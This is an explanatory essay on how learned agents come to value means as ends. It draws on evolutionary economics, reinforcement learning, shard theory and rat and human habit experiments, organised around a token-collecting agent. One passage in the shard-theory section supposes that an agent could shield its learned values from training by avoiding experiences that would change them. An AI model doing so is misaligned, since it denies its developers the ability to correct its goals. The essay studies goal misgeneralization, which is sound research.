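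Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that people care about food and sex, and not only about offspring, because nobody has enough children to learn from experience which choices produce more of them. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each once, picks the one that did better and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on B a third of the time. An individual born with a liking for A always chooses correctly, because selection has favoured that liking over many generations.

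Robson compares this to a chess program. The program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it scores each piece by how much such pieces have contributed to winning in many earlier games. The liking for A is a similar stored valuation, except that the individual inherits it and experiences A as worth having in itself.

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) use a simple model to work out how much utility a means should have. An agent can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds (say, by surviving to reproduce) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Success gives it a utility of 1. Accepting adds a utility of y, whether or not the agent succeeds.

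The true advantage of accepting is Δ = p − q. The agent doesn't know p and q exactly, and estimates the advantage as δ. It therefore accepts when

y + δ > 0

although accepting is right only when Δ > 0. If accepting really raises the chance of success by 0.1 but the agent thinks it lowers it by 0.1, then Δ = 0.1 and δ = −0.1. Without any liking for the act, the agent wrongly refuses. A y of 0.2 brings the total to 0.1, so it accepts and the mistake disappears. But if the agent is accurate and accepting really does lower the chance of success, then Δ = δ = −0.1. The total is still 0.1, and the same liking now causes a mistake.

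The agent has no way to tell these cases apart, since its estimate is −0.1 in both. Whether the liking helps depends on how common they are. If the agent is too pessimistic three times out of four, accepting raises its chance of success by 0.05 on average and the liking is worth having. If each case is equally common, the gains and losses cancel out. Samuelson and Swinkels prove the general rule, which is that the best y satisfies

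average Δ when δ = −y is 0

In other words, the agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average.

Selection can therefore make an agent like an act more even when the agent is already too optimistic about it on average. Suppose the average true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ for each estimate δ. The best y is then 0.2, because the average true advantage is zero when δ is −0.2. If the agent's estimates average 0.4, the true advantage averages only 0.3, so the agent is too optimistic overall. Selection still favors the extra liking because it matters only when the agent is close to undecided, and in those cases the agent is too pessimistic.

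If the agent's estimate is even less informative, so that the average advantage is 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y rises to 1. Since δ can't go below −1, the agent practically always accepts, whatever it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why people can't go long without blinking.

An agent that interprets its information perfectly needs no such liking, so the best y is 0. For an imperfect agent, 0 is best only if its errors happen to cancel out at the point where it is undecided. In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's information about q is pure noise, spread evenly over the same range. The best y is 1/3. By calculation from their setup, this raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time.

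Selection could in principle improve the agent's beliefs instead, but that would be harder. A small mutation can strengthen an animal's taste for carrots, whereas building knowledge of vitamins into its brain would take many coordinated changes. To reflect this, the model restricts the agent to one rule for interpreting all its information. Samuelson and Swinkels show that even with the best such rule, y is still useful when the agent faces a variety of situations.

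The same limitation can make an agent's utility depend on options it turns down. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but badly underestimate the risk of a famine next year. Suppose the best extra utility for choosing steak is 0.1 when it must still be hunted and 0.3 when it is on the table. If steak must give the same pleasure in both cases, selection can set that pleasure at 0.1 and make leaving a visible steak uneaten feel like a loss of 0.2. This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner, since they expect to eat the nuts if they can see them and would feel worse if they resisted.

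The most important result for the collector is that an act's utility should cover only the part of its benefit that the agent doesn't already understand. If an agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. The collector knows that tokens open the box, so it gains nothing from valuing them separately. Its value of 18 for a token counts the same benefit twice. If it were offered something else worth 12 while the box was still full, it would choose the token and lose 3 by its original objective.

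Samuelson and Swinkels's agents never change their own objectives. Each is born with a y and keeps it for life, while selection adjusts y across generations according to how often agents succeed. A liking that once corrected a mistake can therefore start to cause one if conditions change. The agent may know that the act no longer helps and still do it, and only its descendants can lose the liking. Fitness stays fixed throughout and is the standard for judging one y better than another.

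### Utilities that adjust and preferences people choose

*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) lets a person's utility change within a lifetime. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person gets from the result. The two often differ. For example, people considering a move to California expect to be much happier there, but people who live there are no happier than anyone else.

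Robson and Samuelson show how selection could produce this gap. They assume that feelings are limited in strength and that people can't reliably detect very small differences between them. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, people can't notice differences below 0.01, and lifetime fitness ranges from 0 to 1,000 points. If utility rises evenly with fitness, people miss any fitness difference smaller than 10 points.

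An early choice might leave only results from 400 to 500 possible. If the person's utility then adjusts to run from 0 to 1 over that range, they can notice single-point differences and make better choices later. But someone left with the range from 100 to 200 would feel equally good after the same adjustment, so a person who foresaw this would see little reason to aim for the higher range. Selection therefore favors people who don't foresee the adjustment and who choose by a decision utility that differs from the utility they will experience.

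Here *w* moves by design, because its movement serves *u*. The link from choices to fitness and the aim of maximizing fitness both stay fixed. Without that fixed link and aim, Robson and Samuelson couldn't call the adjustment useful.

People can also set out to change what they value. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They judge a future outcome partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have when it occurs. The basic model gives a fixed weight k to the current worldview and 1 − k to the future one.

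Suppose an ambitious person gets 6 units of utility a year from a demanding job and would get only 1 from a quiet life. If they came to value leisure, a quiet life would give them 10. They give their current values a weight of k and the new ones a weight of 1 − k, so they score the change at 1 × k + 10 × (1 − k), or 10 − 9k. They change if this is more than the 6 they get now, which happens when k is below about 0.44. With a k of 0.3, for example, the change scores 7.3, so they make it.

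The person's objective changes in this model, but the weight k and the utilities under each worldview stay fixed. Together these determine which objective the person adopts, much as an ordinary utility function determines which action they take. This model can't explain how the collector came to value tokens, because the collector didn't compare a life of fetching them with its old life and decide to change.

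## How learned agents store value, and when a stored value counts as a goal

The collector never decided to value tokens, so we have to explain its attachment by how it learns. Learning can produce several kinds of result, and only some can work as goals.

### The temporal-difference update

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate values by temporal-difference learning, which compares the agent's estimates at successive moments. After each step, the agent computes

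error = reward + γ × estimate for the next state − estimate for this state

and changes its estimate for this state by a fraction α of the error. This fraction is the learning rate. Ilut and Valchev's agent follows a similar rule, except that its fraction depends on how uncertain it is.

Suppose that someone has emptied the box, and that the agent's estimate is still 9 for the token but has already fallen to 0 for the box. The token's target, meaning the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, is then 0 too. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of what is left, so after n visits the token's estimate is

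9 × 0.9ⁿ

The token's estimated value is 8.1 after one visit and 3.1 after ten. It falls below the berries' 2 on the 15th visit and below 1 on the 21st. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate would stop choosing the token after 15 visits, so its estimate would stay at about 1.9. The estimate would fall below 1 only if the agent still tried the token from time to time.

If the box's estimate also starts at its old value of 10, the token's estimate after n rounds is (9 + n) × 0.9ⁿ, and the agent makes 28 wasted trips instead of 15.

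All of this assumes that the agent is still learning and still receives the original reward. Developers often train a network and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A stored estimate of 9 then stays at 9, even after the agent opens a thousand empty boxes. A frozen network may still respond to new information, such as by picking berries after reading a sign that says the box is empty, but only if it learned to use such information during training.

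The reward can also change while learning continues. Suppose the agent stops being rewarded for prizes, and users who like to see tokens instead give it a score of 5 for each one. The token's estimated value then falls from 9 to 5 and stays there, well above the berries' 2. The update still works correctly, but it now serves a different objective.

### Four forms of storage

The 9 in this example is a value estimate. An agent can also store a habit, a subgoal, or a value estimate that it uses at the end of a short plan.

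A *habit*, in the strict sense that some psychologists now use, contains no value at all. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a model of this kind in 2019, in which repetition alone strengthens a tendency to act. Each time the agent takes an action in some situation,

new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

while the strength of each alternative shrinks toward 0. With an α of 0.1, a habit that starts at 0 has a strength of 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n repetitions. The same 21 visits that bring the token's estimate below 1 would therefore raise the strength of the habit from 0 to 0.89. Prizes don't appear in the formula, so an empty box does nothing to weaken the habit as long as the agent keeps going.

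Something other than habit has to choose the action at first. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report a dopamine signal in mice that fits learning by repetition. In their computer model, a learner that only repeats itself never masters the task, because it goes on repeating its early random choices. When they add a second learner that responds to reward, the first picks up whatever the second keeps choosing and eventually takes over. The habit then preserves a choice that the agent first made for a reward.

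Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, argue that an established habit has little in common with the value estimates researchers have often used to model habits. Those estimates depend entirely on reward, but an established habit doesn't respond to changes in what the action achieves. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also distinguishes repetition from past reward, and adds that repetition weakens the influence of planning.

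An agent that stores a *subgoal* remembers what to aim for and works out how to reach it. In a proposal of this kind by Cushman and Morris, people plan toward goals, and a reward makes them more likely to choose the same goal again (mentioned in Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016, *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*).

Subgoals greatly reduce the work of planning. Without one, an agent might have to compare ten billion ten-step sequences. If it already knows where it should be after five steps, it can plan the two halves separately and compare only 100,000 sequences for each. But it saves this work by not checking whether the halfway point is still worth reaching.

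### The number at the edge of a plan

Keramati and colleagues' own proposal combines planning with stored values, and they call it *plan-until-habit*. (Their "habits" are value estimates, not habits in the strict sense above.) The agent looks k steps ahead, adds up the rewards it expects on the way, and then looks up the stored value of the state it would reach:

value of a plan = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × stored value of the state reached

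If k is 0, the agent doesn't plan and relies only on stored values, but it doesn't need them if k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

Suppose the token is three steps away, opening the box takes a fourth step, and the berries are within reach. The round ends when the agent opens the box or picks the berries. A planner with k = 3 predicts no reward on the way to the token, looks up the token's stored value of 9 at the third step, and scores the trip at 0.9³ × 9, or about 6.6. This is more than the berries' 2, so the planner heads for the token. It does this even if its model correctly predicts that the box is empty, because opening the box is the fourth step and the plan covers only three.

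Within a single act of planning, the stored value at the edge works exactly like a final reward. Suppose a second planner has no stored values but receives a real reward of 9 for reaching the token, where its task ends. It also scores the trip at 0.9³ × 9, so the two planners maximize the same expression and make the same choice. If someone closes the usual path, both will look for another three-step route.

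The effect of more computing power therefore depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent looks four steps ahead, its plan includes the empty box, so the trip's score drops to 0 and the agent chooses the berries. Comparing more three-step routes only makes it better at reaching the token.

The two planners can behave differently if they plan again after every step. The planner with a real reward for the token keeps walking toward it. But once the plan-until-habit agent has taken one step toward the token, its three-step horizon includes the box. Going on now scores 0, while going back for the berries scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it turns around. Back at the start, the box is again beyond the horizon and the trip scores 6.6. The agent walks back and forth forever, without getting either the token or the berries. Because it never picks up a token, the temporal-difference update never corrects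 the stored value of 9. A designer could fix this by having the agent save what it learns from planning.

Dropping the stored value altogether would be worse in ordinary conditions. When the box is full, a three-step planner without stored values would score the trip at 0 and pick the berries every time. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, needed stored values for the same reason, as did the chess program in Robson's comparison. AlphaGo searched ahead and used a trained network to help judge the positions it reached.

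People seem to plan in a similar way. Keramati and colleagues had 30 people make two choices in a row to reach one of four end points, only one of which held a reward at any time. When making the first choice, participants combined planning all the way to the end with planning only one step ahead and using stored values for the rest. The group given 0.7 seconds per choice relied more on the shorter plans than the group given 2 seconds.

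### Direct and amortized optimization

AI researchers also describe the difference between planning and storage as one between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out an answer for its current situation, for example by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer uses many earlier situations to learn a function that maps a situation directly to an answer. Learning this function can take a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use. If a search takes 1,000 units of computation, training takes a million and each use of the trained function takes 1, the amortized optimizer will have used less computation in total after about a thousand decisions.

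A chatbot's developers might have a program that scores answers. They can generate 16 answers to each question and show the user the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimization. Or they can train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers on its first attempt, which is amortized optimization.

With more computing power, a direct optimizer gets closer to whatever its objective ranks highest, which may be unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized optimizer gets closer to the pattern in its training examples. If the box was full in every example, even perfect learning produces only the rule "fetch the token", since the examples contain no information about what to do when the box is empty.

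A direct optimizer uses its objective each time it chooses, but a purely amortized policy may choose without one, because reward has already shaped it by determining which behavior training strengthened. Such a policy can look as if it is pursuing prizes even if nothing in it represents them.

Plan-until-habit mixes the two. An outdated value has the most influence in this combination, because the search can find new ways to reach whatever has a high stored value. A purely amortized agent with the same outdated value would mostly repeat what it did in training.

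### Shard theory

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reinforcement shapes what an agent wants. As *shard theory is it true for humans* recounts, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, mainly as an account of human values that might also apply to AI. On their view, each reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before it, and what the agent ends up wanting depends on which computations are strengthened. They hold that agents don't usually learn to want reward itself.

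*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar sets off a built-in reward circuit, which doesn't distinguish the computations that helped from the baby's other recent ones. It may strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. One of these computations might make the baby reach for bright red disks. If reaching for them keeps leading to sugar, that computation keeps getting stronger, while the ones behind random twitches don't. Over time the child builds up many of these computations, which the theory calls *shards*, and each one steers behavior in the contexts that activate it.

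The token agent would develop in the same way. The computation that makes it approach tokens is active before every prize, so every prize strengthens that computation. The agent doesn't need to represent the token as a means to anything. The theory predicts that simple learners will become attached to many things that have accompanied reward, and the collector is an example.

Small shards are little more than sequences of movements that a particular sight triggers, so they are close to habits. Large shards can include a model of the world and planning. The overview treats large shards as if they were bargaining with each other, and uses this to explain why people avoid experiences that would change them. For example, someone might turn down a place at a top law school because they expect it to strengthen their egotism, and their other values still have enough influence to make them avoid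 that.

If this is right, an agent could also keep its attachment to tokens by avoiding experiences that would weaken it. The formula 9 × 0.9ⁿ assumes that the visits happen, but an agent that can foresee the effects of its own training has some control over whether they do.

Shard theory is still a conjecture. The overview says that the attempt will probably fail, and the theory can't explain why people get better with age at telling which of their past actions were mistakes. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and finds that it fits conditioning, in which people learn to approach things that have accompanied rewards. But the theory leaves out much of the influence of conscious thought. Someone on a diet, for example, may reach for a juice box, remember the diet and take water instead. People also probably get most of the ideas behind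 their long-term plans from others rather than from their own rewards. Leaving out conscious thought matters for the token example, because conscious planning is how a person would notice that a means had stopped being useful.

### Three tests for a goal

All four forms of storage can keep an agent fetching tokens for a while after the box is empty. Three tests help determine whether the token has become a goal.

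The *devaluation test* makes the outcome worthless, in this case by emptying the box, and checks whether the agent still works for the means. An agent that is still learning needs time to adjust before the result is much evidence about its goals, since any learner can be slow.

Someone can then tell the agent that the box is empty and give it time to plan. If it still chooses the token, the stored value has survived fresh planning with correct beliefs, which must include beliefs about the future. If someone will refill the box with probability p before the agent opens it, a token is worth 9p, which is more than the berries' 2 when p is above about 22%. An agent that fetches tokens because it reasonably expects a refill is still treating them as a means.

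An agent that is pursuing tokens will also look for another way to get them if someone blocks the usual path or puts the tokens in an unfamiliar place. One that is only repeating old movements will get stuck or stop.

A stored value counts as a goal if it passes all three tests. The four forms do quite differently:

| What the agent stores | Survives devaluation? | Survives fresh planning with correct beliefs? | Finds new routes? |
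|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Until learning corrects it, or indefinitely if frozen | No | Mostly by trial and error |
| Habit | Yes, while the agent keeps repeating it | No, though the habit may override the plan | No |
| Subgoal | Yes, while the agent takes it for granted | Only if planning never questions it | Yes |
| Value at the edge of a plan | Yes, if the box is beyond the edge | Only if the plan stops before the box | Yes |

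A value estimate does not count as a goal because fresh planning replaces the 9 with 0. Until then, the 9 can still make the agent favor a new route. If the agent enters an unfamiliar corridor next to a token, the temporal-difference update raises the corridor's estimate toward 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent becomes more likely to go that way again.

Habits are harder to classify, since people sometimes act on a habit even after deciding not to. Someone who has changed jobs may set off for the old office even though they know where they work now. If the road were closed, they would hardly look for another way there, which suggests that they don't want to go to the old office, although an observer who saw only the drive might think they did.

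A subgoal can pass all three tests. If an agent's planning always starts from "get a token" and never checks what the token leads to, the agent will go on getting tokens by any route it can find, even when it knows the box is empty. That agent is a collector, even if it doesn't store a number for what a token is worth. If the same agent sometimes checks its subgoals against the prizes they lead to, the token is only a means. Whether a stored subgoal counts as a goal therefore depends partly on whether anything in the agent reviews it.

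When an agent applies a stored value at the point where its plan ends, its choice depends on how far ahead it looks. The three-step planner chooses the token despite knowing that the box is empty, but the four-step planner chooses the berries. Letting an agent plan further ahead can therefore show whether it is shortsighted or a true collector, because a collector goes for the token however far ahead it looks.

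A collector that values the token at 1 would choose berries worth 2 over it, but would choose the token over berries worth 0.5, so testers should also vary the value of the berries.

### Networks without a goal slot

These tests may seem to assume that an agent stores its goals separately from its beliefs and skills. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that training is unlikely to produce an agent with a separate "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. The essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who explains that full separation is inefficient. An agent that could pursue any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to its current one, and it couldn't save computation by learning shortcuts for patterns that recur in a particular task.

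According to the essay, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and talk of goals is just a way of categorizing its behavior. If so, asking whether a network stores the token as a means or an end may seem meaningless.

But the three tests concern behavior, so they don't require the agent to have a goal slot. They show what the agent does when the box is empty, when it knows the box is empty, and when the usual path is closed. The results matter to anyone who wants prizes, wherever in the network the cause of the behavior lies. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behavior can use the tests to sort those patterns.

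Passing these tests also doesn't prove that the network contains anything like a planner. A building with 20 doors, each open or shut, has more than a million possible layouts. If an agent reaches the token in nearly all of a large random sample of layouts that it never saw in training, it might still be using heuristics. But heuristics that work this generally will get it to the token in new situations, just as a goal would.

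The essay also uses an example to warn against identifying goals by looking inside a system. A hospital system generates many plans for an operation, estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate, so it has an explicit inner objective. The essay predicts that a very long search would turn up plans that exploit flaws in the estimates, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than clever schemes for preventing lawsuits. An inspector who found the inner objective could therefore badly mispredict what the system would do. The same could happen with a stored value at the edge of a plan, since a long enough search might find an object that the network scores at 9 although it is not a token.

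The essay also discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of these the frog was aiming at, and that natural selection couldn't explain it. According to the essay, goals don't have such precise contents. The tests can't supply them either. Emptying the box can distinguish a goal of getting tokens from a goal of getting prizes, but not from a goal of getting other small round objects. That would take another experiment, and there will always be some distinction that nobody has tested.

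The tests also miss some ways an agent's values can affect its choices. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different meal. She wouldn't go out of her way to obey the dietary law, so obeying it isn't one of her goals on the three tests, but Aronowitz thinks Masha's way of dividing the options is still part of what she values.

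A learned agent can assign values only to situations it can tell apart. Suppose the token agent can't tell full boxes from empty ones, and half the boxes are empty. Its estimates settle around 5 for opening a box and 4.5 for the token. It will fetch tokens every time, even when anyone else could see that the box is empty. It can't represent the fact that this particular box is empty, so although it looks like a collector, nobody can give it the correct belief that the fresh-planning test requires.

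## Evidence from animals and people that means become ends

Psychologists have used the devaluation test on rats since the early 1980s. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat some pellets and makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets, so the rat can't learn from new ones that pressing is no longer worthwhile. It has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. All rats press less when nothing comes out, so the experimenter compares this rat with others that still like the pellets.

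In a 1982 experiment by the psychologist C. D. Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets were paired with illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as rats whose pellets were still good. The rats with less training evidently took the outcome into account. The others might have been routine-followers, estimators or collectors, since all three keep pressing for a while when no pellets come.

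### Rats that have to taste the change

Even a rat with little training may keep pressing the lever if it hasn't tasted the pellets since it was ill. In experiments from the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that only rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed less in the final test. Similarly, a moderately trained rat that learned to press while hungry and is now full presses less only if it has already tried the pellets on a full stomach.

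Dickinson and Balleine explain in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994) that hunger doesn't directly change the value an animal assigns to the outcome of its action. The animal has to learn that value by encountering the outcome while hungry, a process they call *incentive learning*. Hunger does directly change the pull of sights and sounds that have accompanied food, even if the animal has never eaten that food while hungry.

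None of the three agents in the token example fits these rats exactly. Suppose that instead of emptying the box, someone makes the prizes bitter. An agent traces the steps from token to box to prize and looks up the prize's value, which is still recorded as 10. Its plan values the token at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it fetches the token, and it would look for another route if someone closed the usual one. It looks like a collector, but only because it has never tasted a bitter prize. If one taste changes the 10 to −5, the next plan values the token at −4.5 and the agent stops at once.

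The outdated number here belongs to the end, and more planning can't correct it. The four economic models leave no room for this, because their agents know in advance how much utility each outcome would give them. A tester who wants to identify a collector must therefore let the agent experience the changed outcome, as well as tell it about the change. (Robert Rescorla later published evidence that rats don't always need the extra taste.)

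Long training changes the pattern again. In a 1995 experiment, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats extensively to press for food pellets. Full rats then pressed somewhat less than hungry ones, whether or not they had ever eaten the pellets while full. Several researchers conclude that after long training, hunger and fullness affect the action directly, without changing the value of the outcome. If so, a drop in pressing doesn't always mean that the rat values the pellets less.

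### What long practice leaves behind

Evidence from the brain makes it less likely that a highly trained rat that keeps pressing a lever has come to value pressing for its own sake. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, review experiments on the striatum, deep in the brain. When researchers disabled its outer upper part, rats with an established habit became sensitive to devaluation again. These rats must still have known what the lever produced and that they no longer wanted it. That fits the routine-follower, which only has to look in the box. It could also fit a collector, but only if disabling this region also removed the value the rat had come to place on pressing.

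In another experiment they review, mice pressed the same kind of lever for the same pellets in two settings. The mice took the value of the pellets into account in one setting and pressed out of habit in the other. An animal that valued pressing for its own sake would presumably value it in both settings.

Watson and colleagues also warn that researchers usually infer a habit from the absence of a difference. If rats press as much for bad pellets as for good ones, researchers conclude that the pressing is habitual. But rats would also show no difference if they were confused, or if they had noticed the pellets were missing and were trying things out. And a small sample can hide a real difference.

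Averages can hide habits as well. In one human study, about a third of participants worked more for a food they still wanted than for one they no longer wanted, while the rest worked about equally for both. The group average still showed a clear difference, so a standard analysis would have classified the whole group as goal-directed.

Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people through extra training, and five experiments by Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to do so. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues did find a habit in people who had practiced responding to particular images for four days and then had to learn different responses. The old responses intruded only when people had to answer within roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. With more time, people answered correctly, as a routine-follower would, whereas a collector would have used the extra time to get what it had come to value.

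A study of obsessive-compulsive disorder comes closer to showing a means that became an end. In *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, patients and healthy volunteers practiced sequences of finger movements on a smartphone every day for a month. The researchers then tested whether performing the sequences had become rewarding in itself. Both groups switched to a new sequence when it paid more money. But when the sequences differed in physical effort instead, the patients strongly preferred the one they had practiced, and the researchers suggest that it had acquired a value of its own. However, some patients also reported that practicing relieved their symptoms, so for them the sequence may have been a means to relief.

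### A habit of choosing goals

People can also form habits about what to aim for. Experiments on these habits extend a standard laboratory game called the two-step task. The player chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but about one time in five the colors are swapped. The player then makes another choice, which may earn a reward.

Suppose a player goes left, unexpectedly lands on yellow and wins there. A planner will go right next time, because right usually leads to yellow. A player who relies on stored action values will go left again, because that was followed by a win. People typically do some of each. Critics objected that the second pattern might come from planners who choose a whole sequence, such as "left, then left", and carry it out without attending to the screen in between.

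Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested this objection by replacing the win-or-nothing outcome with payoffs from −5 to 5. With these payoffs, planning with whole sequences can't produce the pattern that stored values produce. People still showed that pattern, and they also used whole sequences, so the same person can both estimate values and follow routines.

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, adapted the game to separate a habit of choosing an action from a habit of choosing a goal. Each round offered two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. All four had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

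The important rounds were those that ended in green. Suppose someone picks action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and gets a reward. If the next round offers actions 3 and 4, the three kinds of learner behave differently:

- A pure planner learns only that green pays well. All four actions are equally likely to lead to green, so the reward gives no reason to prefer 3 or 4.
- Someone with a habit of action gives the credit to action 1, which isn't on offer, so the reward again makes no difference.
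- Someone with a habit of choosing goals gives the credit to *aiming for blue*. They aim for blue again, work out that action 3 leads there, and pick it.

Suppose aiming for blue and aiming for red both have a stored value of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 10 raises the value of aiming for blue to 4.6. This tips the choice toward action 3, even though action 3 has produced no reward and blue had nothing to do with the reward of 10.

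Across several experiments, people behaved in this third way. Past reward affected which goal they chose, and they then planned how to reach it. Cushman and Morris think this combination is efficient. A journalist needs interviews every day, so storing "get interviews" as a goal worth having makes sense, but reaching a president takes a different plan from reaching a dissident.

In the token example, this would be the agent with a stored subgoal, which is a collector if it never reviews that subgoal. But here the stored value of the goal responds to reward, so the agent may be an estimator whose estimates are about goals. To tell which it is, an experimenter would have to make blue worthless, tell people so, and see whether they still aimed for it.

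Morris's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Habits of thought*, provides partial evidence that means become ends. He found that people keep setting goals they have been rewarded for, even when they know those rewards are irrelevant to their present situation. This is closer to the collector, because these people have the correct belief and make the choice anyway. But people can know a fact without using it in a plan, and those who don't consider what to aim for never use it.

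In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether goal habits outlast their rewards. Their 86 participants watched fields of moving shapes and judged the color, shape or direction of motion, depending on a cue. Participants received rewards for 85% of correct answers about one of these features and 15% of correct answers about the other two. After nearly 600 rounds and a six-minute break, they did 192 more rounds, knowing there would be no rewards.

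Participants were still faster and more accurate on the rule that had paid well. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high, which would raise someone from 74% correct to about 77%. But in the unrewarded rounds, Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign that this rule interfered with the others. The cue also told participants which rule to use, so they could never choose the old one when another was better. The results therefore show that the rewards made participants better at pursuing a goal, but not that the rewards made them want it.

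### Points that buy nothing better

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Medium Maximization* (2003), by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, used something much like a token. The paper calls it a "medium", meaning something like points or money that people get for their effort and exchange for what they want. In one experiment, participants chose between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. They could exchange 60 points for vanilla ice cream or 100 for pistachio, and the points had no other use.

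Most people chose the longer task, although most also said they preferred vanilla. When Hsee and colleagues left out the points and offered the same ice creams directly for the same tasks, most people chose the shorter task and vanilla.

Suppose someone values vanilla at 6 and pistachio at 5, and the extra work lowers the value of the long task by 0.5. The short task is then better by 1.5, so if they still choose the long task, they must value the extra 40 points in themselves at more than 1.5.

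This is better evidence for the collector than the studies of rats, because the participants knew exactly what the points would buy and had time to think. Some may have guessed that pistachio was better because it required more points, but that is hard to reconcile with their stated preference for vanilla.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a means becomes an end, because the participants had never seen these points before and had no time to grow attached to them. They may have learned from experience that more money or a higher score is usually better, and applied that rule without checking it. If so, they resemble the estimator, using a stored valuation of points in general. Asking people which ice cream they want just before they choose a task could test this. An estimator should then switch to the short task, while a collector should still want the points.

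### Means–ends fusion

The psychologists Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* that people are intrinsically motivated when an activity and its goal fuse in their minds, so that they see the activity as its own end. Fusion varies in degree, and Kruglanski and colleagues name four conditions that increase it: the activity and the goal occur together repeatedly, the connection between them is unique, the two are similar, and the goal follows the activity quickly.

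Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* cites pigeons that peck for food as evidence that repetition can turn a means into an end. The birds become visibly excited while pecking, as if the excitement of eating had transferred to the pecking. But a bird that pecked only because it expected food would also be excited, so the excitement is evidence of a new end only if it continues after the food stops.

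Most of the evidence for uniqueness comes from experiments that add a goal. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised children who already enjoyed drawing an award with a gold star and a red ribbon for doing it. Later, with no award on offer, these children drew much less than before. Drawing had been an end, and the award seems to have made it more of a means. The experiment shows that the line between means and ends can move, but the change was from end toward means, the opposite of the collector's.

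Fishbach and Woolley also report that young children ate fewer carrots after hearing that carrots would help them read or count. A second goal may have weakened the link between carrots and pleasure, as the theory implies. The children may also have concluded that food with such benefits probably doesn't taste good, which would be a change of belief.

Extra goals don't always reduce motivation. Paid firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help others signed up for more overtime than those who had only one of these motives. Fishbach and Woolley argue that having too few reasons for an activity can make it seem not worth doing. This is plausible, but it makes the uniqueness condition harder to test, because the theory is then consistent with a new goal either raising or lowering motivation.

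The similarity condition helps explain gambling. Winning money is part of gambling itself, though people usually treat money as an outside reward. In a 1975 study, Kruglanski and colleagues found that payment increased people's interest in games that were about money and reduced it in games that weren't.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the timing of rewards. In experiments by Woolley and Fishbach published in 2018, people who got a bonus sooner were more intrinsically motivated than people who got it later. One measure was whether people wanted to continue a task, such as finding the last difference between two pictures, after the session had ended and they had been paid. This is a mild form of the devaluation test, since the pay no longer depended on the task and some people continued anyway. But continuing took only a little time, and they may have wanted to finish what they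 had started.

In the theory, fusion has two effects. People come to see the activity as more useful for reaching the goal, a belief that an empty box could correct, as with the estimator. They also begin to feel during the activity what they would feel on reaching the goal. If that feeling persists when they know the goal is out of reach, the activity is rewarding in itself, as the token is for the collector. Questionnaires about enjoyment can't separate the two effects while the activity still leads to the goal.

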